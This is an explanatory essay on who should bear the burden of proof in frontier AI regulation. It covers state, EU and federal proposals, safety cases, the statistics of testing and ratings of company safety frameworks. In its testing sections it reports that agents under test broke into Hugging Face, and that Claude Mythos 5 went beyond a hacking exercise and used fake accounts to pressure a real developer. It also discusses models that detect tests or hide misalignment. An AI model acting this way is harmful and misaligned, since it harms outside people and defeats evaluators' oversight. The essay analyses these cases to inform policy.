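California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. SB 53, a less strict law that took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure instead. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), certain developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, post a report before making a new model available, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents.

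New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, is very similar. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a 1 percent chance of killing 51 people counts.

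Under both laws, the company chooses its tests, decides which results would be worrying and judges whether the model is fit for release, without needing any official's agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find violations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to learn. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, it argues, while governments that wait may leave people exposed, so the law has companies disclose evidence that can inform later policy. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but SB 53 doesn't give any agency the power to hold back a model if a report reveals a serious danger.

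In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals in form, but the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a year's fines would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue.

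The RAISE Act sets larger penalties for companies that withhold required documents, mislead the public about catastrophic risk or break their own frameworks. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A company that reasonably but wrongly believes its model is safe can therefore say so and release it without breaking this law. The penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to promise little in it, although the law lists topics every framework must cover.

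MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped the requirement for independent audits that appeared in earlier drafts. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification.

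The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied, not whether the model is safe. If a company's framework promises only a test that misses many dangerous models, an auditor can confirm that the company ran the test properly, but passing it is still weak evidence that the model is safe. The audit mainly guards against companies that skip tests or misreport the results. This protection is useful, given how many chemical companies in Europe filed incomplete dossiers.

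### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold for a frontier model. The model keeps that status unless the developer convinces the European Commission otherwise. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

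A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show compliance in another adequate way. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to define acceptable risk in advance and to release a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable, how much margin for error they have left, and what would make the explanation fail. Such a report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

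Of these laws, this comes closest to requiring proof of safety before release. However, each company writes its own criteria, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first. Cooley groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules about assessment and disclosure, which is a fair description of what they require at release.

The Commission has much more power once a model is on the market. Since August 2026, it has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But before it can ask for new safeguards, its own evaluation has to raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Part of the burden of proof therefore returns to the authorities at this stage, as it does when they want to restrict a chemical.

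### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and reports much like those in the state laws, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow their frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verifier with a federal license.

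The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines this to mean that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This test is essentially the decision threshold from the earlier worked example.

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and it has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. An additional safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, but the definition doesn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The old American chemicals law had nearly the opposite fault: it made the government rule out every milder option before imposing a ban.

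King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in the law, because verifiers can adapt as AI and safety practices change. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is less adaptable. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise this figure but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law.

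A verifier couldn't stop a release. It would have to report at least every six months, but not necessarily before a new model comes out. If it recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to say what it was doing about them. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that don't hire a verifier or don't reply. Later regulations would determine when a company must make the changes. If the verifier found that a model fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

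The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would run it, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this standard. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time, so the government would have to keep justifying the suspension.

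A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but only on the grounds that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Unlike the chemicals act, the bill gives companies no choice of court.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the California law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and prove its case there.

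Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question under Anthropic's draft "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. This could change the result even with the same evidence. Suppose a judge puts the chance that the danger is real at 40 percent, but thinks a reasonable official could put it above 50 percent. The judge would probably leave the order in place under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the government would lose if the judge required a preponderance of the evidence. The model would presumably also stay available under the draft while the court considered the petition.

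The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of failing to block it. Suppose blocking a model would cost $2 billion, but leaving it available carries a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm of leaving it available is $5 billion, which is more than the cost of blocking it, so the court should block it. The court would first have to find that the possible harm exceeded $1 billion, but the draft doesn't require it to treat a $100 billion disaster as worse than a $1 billion one. The law shouldn't depend on a judge being sensible enough to do so anyway, though one might.

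Critics also dislike the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under both proposals, companies could pay the people who check them, but a verifier that did poor work could lose its license under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

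Both proposals would override much of the state legislation on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic had said in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals (Quartz, 2026).

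Anthropic answered that the draft put those proposals into legal language. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson called them "sensible policies." Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see the proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the draft asked for too little, even as an opening offer.

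A better argument for involving a court comes from June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models and the company blocked access to them for all users. The Cato Institute notes that the administration gave no public explanation. Anthropic has reason to want officials to prove their case to someone independent. The Institute for Law & AI also thinks the episode shows the need for a transparent and legally sound process, but it praised the broader draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

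The FRONTIER Act deals with the same worry by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They would have to give written reasons. An administration might still avoid these limits by citing a different kind of reason for the restriction.

An independent court may be a strong enough safeguard, since judges can act quickly in emergencies. The draft would be much better if it let Commerce suspend a model while the court decided, and required the court to weigh the harm on both sides.

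| Law or proposal | Who must supply evidence | What the evidence must show | Who judges it | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Developer | How it assessed and managed the risk | Developer | Nobody under these laws |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | The same, and that it complied | Outside auditor | Nobody under this law |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | That the risk is acceptable by its own criteria | Developer, then the Commission | The Commission, after release |
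| FRONTIER Act | Developer; Commerce for an order | That benefits outweigh risk; for an order, an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed verifier; Commerce for an order | Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer; Commerce for a block | For a block, a foreseeable and imminent risk | Outside evaluator; a court for a block | A court, if Commerce asks |

Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

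Anthropic has promised to revise its draft. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hadn't read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). It is unclear whether a new version would keep the same role for the court.

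### Proving harm afterward

The government or an injured person can also sue a developer after something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

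The party that sues ordinarily bears the burden of persuasion, so California will probably have to show that OpenAI's safeguards fell short and that the company should have seen the danger. The state has an advantage over a regulator who receives only published reports, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents.

The attack happened during a test, so a rule requiring proof of safety before release might not have prevented it. New York's law makes companies plan for risks from internal use. But if nobody is hurt, they have to report a loss of control only when it causes more than $1 billion in damage or involves certain kinds of deception by the model. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report any loss of control.

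The three state laws don't let private citizens sue over violations, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. But New York's law leaves existing legal remedies in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The claimant might have trouble proving that the model caused the harm, and the law expressly allows the developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

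Lawsuits also give companies too little reason for caution if a disaster would cost more than they could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion, and less if some victims can't prove their claims.

Victims would find it even harder to sue a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. They could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. The government could still revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them.

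## Can a developer show that a frontier model is safe enough?

If a law required developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, they would probably have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument much like the report that Europe's code of practice calls for. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that test results alone don't qualify, because the developer also has to argue that those results justify a release.

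Safety cases come from older industries. Governments used to give energy, chemical and transport companies detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow every rule without asking what else might go wrong. Under the safety case approach, companies had to ask that question themselves.

A safety case has four parts:

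- The *scope* describes the model, its safeguards, who can use it and how long the argument holds.
- The *objective* is what the developer has to prove, such as a limit on the risk.
- The *arguments* explain why the evidence is good enough to meet the objective.
- The *evidence* includes test results, expert opinions and records of how the developer got them.

Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise, so the developer has the burden of persuasion. Reviewers also need a standard of proof, because the objective doesn't specify how sure they must be that the developer has met it.

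In a sample objective from Buhl and colleagues, the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million per year. This limit would allow one expected death every 10,000 years if the event killed exactly 1,000 people, but about 800 a year if it killed everyone on Earth. A regulator would therefore need stricter limits for larger disasters.

Developers can choose among four main kinds of argument, each with its own weak point:

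| Argument | What the developer claims | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests that miss some of its abilities |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | A gap in the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't | Good behavior that occurs only in tests |
| Deference | Other AI systems have checked that it won't | Checkers with the same faults as the model |

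Buhl and colleagues expect the first safety cases to argue that models lack dangerous abilities, since developers already test for these. They think convincing arguments for much more capable models will probably require research breakthroughs. They acknowledge little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, although most people who use them consider them effective.

### What safety engineers object to

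*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method behind it. An aircraft engine, it points out, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed tests such as having birds fired at it. AI developers, by contrast, typically finish a model, look for dangerous behavior and argue that the model is safe to release because they found none. Feakins and colleagues write that this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry.

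Under one proposal, developers would list the possible hazards at the start, remove the ones they can, reduce the others and write down the remaining risk. A named person would then have to accept that risk or pay to reduce it further. In Britain, the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable," meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

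One example is a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The model picks up the relevant knowledge from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of that knowledge because there is too much data. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another safeguard because this training is imperfect. Whoever is responsible has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as the model flattering its users more.

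*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds that safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. But the criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend that developers start the safety case during design and keep updating it after release.

The comparison with engines is also limited because nobody can calculate how a change in training will affect everything a model does, whereas engineers can calculate how a thicker fan blade will respond to a bird. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for AI. A record of careful development is most convincing when the connection to safety is obvious, such as when a developer has excluded instructions for growing dangerous viruses from the training data. For most other decisions,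 developers still have to test the model to see what effect they had.

### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

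| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take 3 million trials without a failure, which would cost $30 million at $10 a trial. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. If the developer retrained the model to fix the fault, it might have to start again, because the retrained model would be a different one.

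Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A model used a billion times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. That would be tolerable if each failure were a rude answer, but not if it were working instructions for a weapon. To show that the model meets Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, the developer would need about 30 million independent years of use without a disaster.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in a 1993 article about software for systems such as aircraft. The most critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a system for that long, and even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century.

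Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a Bayesian can't get around this with a neutral prior. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. In a simple version of their model, each hour of testing without a failure adds one hour to the median time until the first failure. To reach a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, someone must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

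A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed, if the developer can justify it. Suppose a developer has an explanation of why a safeguard can never fail, and reviewers think it is 90 percent likely to be right. Suppose also that if the explanation is wrong, the safeguard fails once in 10,000 uses. About 7,500 trials without a failure would then make the reviewers 95 percent sure that the safeguard never fails. Without the prior, they would need about 3 million such trials even to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

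But this reduction in trials depends on how a flawed safeguard would behave. If it failed only once in 500,000 uses, the reviewers would need about 370,000 trials. They also need a reason for the 90 percent that doesn't come from the same tests. Engineers can often get one from physics or from long experience with similar designs. AI developers have much less of either to draw on, and even a good explanation may contain an unnoticed mistake.

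### Why tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will meet after release. For frontier models, this assumption fails in at least two ways.

The model may detect that it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model detects 99 percent of tests and behaves well in all of them. Then only 30 of 3,000 trials show what it would do in real use, so if all the trials succeed, they support an upper bound on its failure rate of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it detects every test, more trials don't help.

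This problem has already complicated an investigation. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

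Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about why. The improvement would be a reason to trust the newer models more in real use if it came from better training, but it would give little reason if they had just become better at noticing tests.

Users also do things that testers don't think of. Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If tests covered only 90 percent of real use, they wouldn't show how the model behaves in the other 10 percent, even if the model passed every one.

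Some users deliberately look for failures. A model might refuse all but one in a million harmful requests, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate for ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to this danger, and a developer can learn more about it by paying skilled people to attack the model for a month than by running another million ordinary trials.

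The model's abilities can also change after the tests, as people find better ways to prompt it or train it further. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement and must write a new safety case once the model exceeds that margin.

### Proving danger and ruling it out

One bad run can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, but no number of good runs can rule that out. Mythos 5 acted outside an exercise in 9 of 43 runs, which left no doubt that it would sometimes do so. If all 43 runs had gone well, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would still have been about 7 percent, by the rule of three.

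When tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, it matters a great deal whether a company needs proof of danger before adding safeguards or proof of safety before leaving them out. Suppose tests leave a 30 percent chance that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A company that adds safeguards only when the chance is above 50 percent will release the model without them, while a company that leaves them out only when the chance is below 5 percent will add them.

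Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards anyway because, unlike with all its earlier models, it could not clearly rule the ability out. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and programs that blocked dangerous answers about such weapons.

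Anthropic had in effect given itself the burden of persuasion, so inconclusive tests counted in favor of more protection. Users still got the model and lost little beyond some harmless answers that the filters blocked by mistake. If failing to rule out the danger had meant not releasing the model, wrongly withholding it would have done far more harm, and the company would have had a stronger motive to find the tests reassuring.

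Ruling out dangerous abilities has since become harder. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't use these tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend in earlier models, information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make. It is reasonable to form a posterior from such evidence, but the evidence is weaker than a clear failure on a test would be.

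### A developer's case and its reviewers

Anthropic has published several reports that resemble safety cases. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was "very low, but not fully negligible." By August 2026, the company had raised its rating of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low."

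Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to train misaligned models, the details of how it trained its current models, and the results of alignment tests.

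The first of these treats Anthropic's earlier models as a reference class. Together, the four could be strong evidence. If each were three times as likely with a safe model as with a misaligned one, and all were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 81. But a model that could hide its aims might have passed several of these checks for the same reason its predecessors did, and the combined ratio would then be much closer to 3. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often, and hide their abilities better, than Anthropic believes.

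In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

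These conclusions are consistent, because a low estimate of risk can come from a prior about what current models can do, even if the developer's evidence adds little. But a case that depends on models' limited abilities will get weaker as models improve. An agency that required only a best guess that the risk was low might have accepted Anthropic's case, while one that required Anthropic to rule out misalignment with confidence would have rejected it.

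The review is fairly weak evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose such a review would find the risk low 90 percent of the time when it is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of low risk, which would reduce a 10 percent chance of high risk to about 7 percent. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

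METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the report, on the risk that AI will take over much of AI research and speed it up dangerously. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support a "very low" rating for this risk. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests for the ability to automate AI research had stopped being useful because the models did too well on them (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

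The same summary reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of the filters meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse, and revised its earlier risk rating as a result. A control argument in a safety case written during those months could have been well reasoned and still have relied on a safeguard that wasn't fully working.

Outsiders often can't check such arguments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgment.

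Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of verifying safety cases is premature because companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She would rather companies and outside investigators produced much more evidence and published as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator. Her proposal amounts to a heavier burden of production, which could improve decisions even if no developer can yet meet a strict burden of persuasion.

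### Ratings of companies' safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that companies publish could serve as starting points for safety cases, but a developer would also have to show that following its framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and weighted it by importance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider." The overall score gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and organizes its decisions.

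| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
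| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. The raters work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

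The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not how safe their models are. A careful company would score badly if its document were vague, and a company could score well on detailed promises that it breaks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. The scores also don't measure whether the promised tests are any good. Other raters, who also consider companies' research and reports on particular models, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

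Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants proof of safety. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. If a developer hasn't set a limit, reviewers have no objective to compare its results with, even if it reports thousands of successful tests.

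## Which burden of proof suits frontier AI deployment?

Developers can't yet give strong evidence that a highly capable model is safe, and regulators can rarely show in advance that a particular model is dangerous, so whoever has the burden of persuasion will often lose. Some people want to put the burden on developers, some want to put it on regulators, some would make it heavier as models become more capable, and some would rather concentrate on getting better evidence.

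### Should developers have to show safety first?

In 2023, some people who tested models for dangerous abilities assumed that a company could release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. A proposal from that year would have reversed this by requiring developers to give a government body evidence that a model was safe. The best argument for this rule is that developers know the most about their models and can afford the most research, while outside testers are few, have little time, and may miss a dangerous ability. Developers also have little reason to help testers if they can release a model whenever the testers find nothing.

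*Affirmative safety* (2024) develops this idea into a plan for regulators. The regulator would list the main kinds of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for losing control of AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's behavior, its internal workings or its training. For example, a developer might have to pick out the deceptive models in a group that all behave identically, using only tools that examine their internal workings. Doing this reliably would provide evidence that holds even if models can tell when they are being tested.

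It is unclear whether the limits apply to each model or to each year. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model and companies released 20 a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit for losing control also seems too high for the worst outcome, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths.

A statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, goes further. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Developers would therefore bear the burden of persuasion, with both scientists and the public, before they built the system.

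The public may be harder to convince. In almost all of the 20 countries where the Pew Research Center asked about genetically modified food, more people thought it unsafe than safe, despite decades of reassuring studies. A government that waited for public support might never permit a safe technology. But people can reasonably want a say in a risk to everyone, as the villagers near the chemical plant did, even if experts think the risk is small.

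Critics answer that requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. The requirement makes sense when engineers know how to build something safely and the law has to make companies do it, as with bridges. Nobody knows what such a proof would look like for a highly capable model, so an agency might refuse to approve any. It might instead accept 6,000 pages of paperwork that only the largest companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow, such as that the model never uses racial slurs.

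Supporters reply that they want strong evidence, not conclusive proof. This is a good reply only if the regulator sets a standard that some developer could meet.

Some people who want AI development to slow down also object to the rule. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, agrees that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. But Westover thinks the rule will probably let dangerous models through instead of acting as a ban, because the arguments will be confusing and auditors will face strong pressure to let development continue. Suppose auditors approve 95 percent of safe models and 80 percent of dangerous ones. Approval then lowers a 10 percent chance of danger only to about 9 percent, though the public may think it shows that the model is safe. Westover also thinks that a check before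 release may come too late, because a company's discoveries can be dangerous if stolen, even if the company never releases a model.

The same burden of proof and written standard could become a ban or a formality, probably depending on who judges the evidence. Officials who expect to be blamed for any disaster may refuse nearly every deployment, while auditors who depend on developers for their income may approve almost all of them.

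The other common objection is that such a rule would have stifled earlier technologies. Governments usually let inventors go ahead and stepped in once people noticed harm, as they did with leaded gasoline, the pesticide DDT and asbestos. These cases are evidence against waiting for harm, but the same approach also allowed many useful inventions whose makers could not have proved them safe beforehand.

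But few supporters want the rule for every invention. They think AI is different because it can act by itself and help to invent other technologies. Some say that asking them to justify this distinction is like asking them to prove that dragons are harder to transport than cattle. Their opponents accept that AI may eventually need strict rules, but think most of the arguments for danger are still too theoretical. The two sides mostly disagree about which reference class AI belongs to, and therefore about the prior probability of harm.

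### Should regulators have to show danger first?

People who put the burden on regulators often argue that officials know too little to write good rules in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but couldn't tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have required pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. By June 2026, Amodei thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger clear enough for binding rules. On this view, advocates of regulation had the burden of proof and have now met it.

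In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new technologies slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Governments would then have time to notice problems and respond. They also think many safeguards belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or a scam, but an email filter can still block the scam. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen such defenses than restrict who can build AI, because restrictions might leave society dependent on a few powerful companies.

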